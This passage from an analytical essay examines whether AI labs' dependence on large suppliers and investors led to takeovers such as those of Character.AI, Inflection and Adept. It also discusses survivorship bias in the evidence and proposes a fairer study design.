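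Character.AI is harder to explain this way, because in the same data it had between 5% and 10% of visits, more than either Pi or Anthropic's Claude that month. But popularity with people who mostly don't pay is a poor guide to whether a lab can afford its next model. Anthropic went on to earn most of its revenue from businesses, and visit figures largely exclude business use.

Weak sales and dependence are also hard to separate, because a lab with little revenue needs investors more. The choice of buyer distinguishes them. If dependence drives takeovers, a struggling lab should usually end up with the company that already supplies or funds it. Character.AI did and Inflection partly did, but Adept apparently didn't, and three cases are too few to settle the question.

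### The labs missing from the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-documented labs partly because they survived long enough to produce lawsuits and a prospectus. This can make dependence look less dangerous than it is. Suppose ten labs each rely on one supplier. Suppliers absorb the six with the least room to refuse, and one of the remaining four boards later gives way in a dispute. A study of the survivors would find that 25% of boards lost their power. Counting the absorbed labs as losses too, the figure is 70%. (These numbers are invented.)

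The same problem affects judgments about which protections work. According to the law firm Weil, when the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, it focused on Anthropic's compute and distribution deals not being exclusive. But Inflection wasn't tied to Microsoft for compute either, so non-exclusive deals aren't enough to explain Anthropic's independence. Having other suppliers may still help, but Anthropic's survival alone doesn't show that it does.

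The bias could also exaggerate the danger. Not every absorbed lab had a board that wanted to stay independent, and a willing sale shouldn't count as a defeat. The sample also leaves out labs that closed without finding a buyer, some of which may have failed because they had no large partner.

A fairer test would begin with every company that had raised at least, say, $100 million to train its own models by the end of 2023. An analyst would record each company's suppliers, cash and revenue on that date, using only documents from the time, and then follow every company, including those that closed. For the absorbed labs, the most useful records would be board minutes from the weeks before the deal, which could show whether any director wanted to refuse it.
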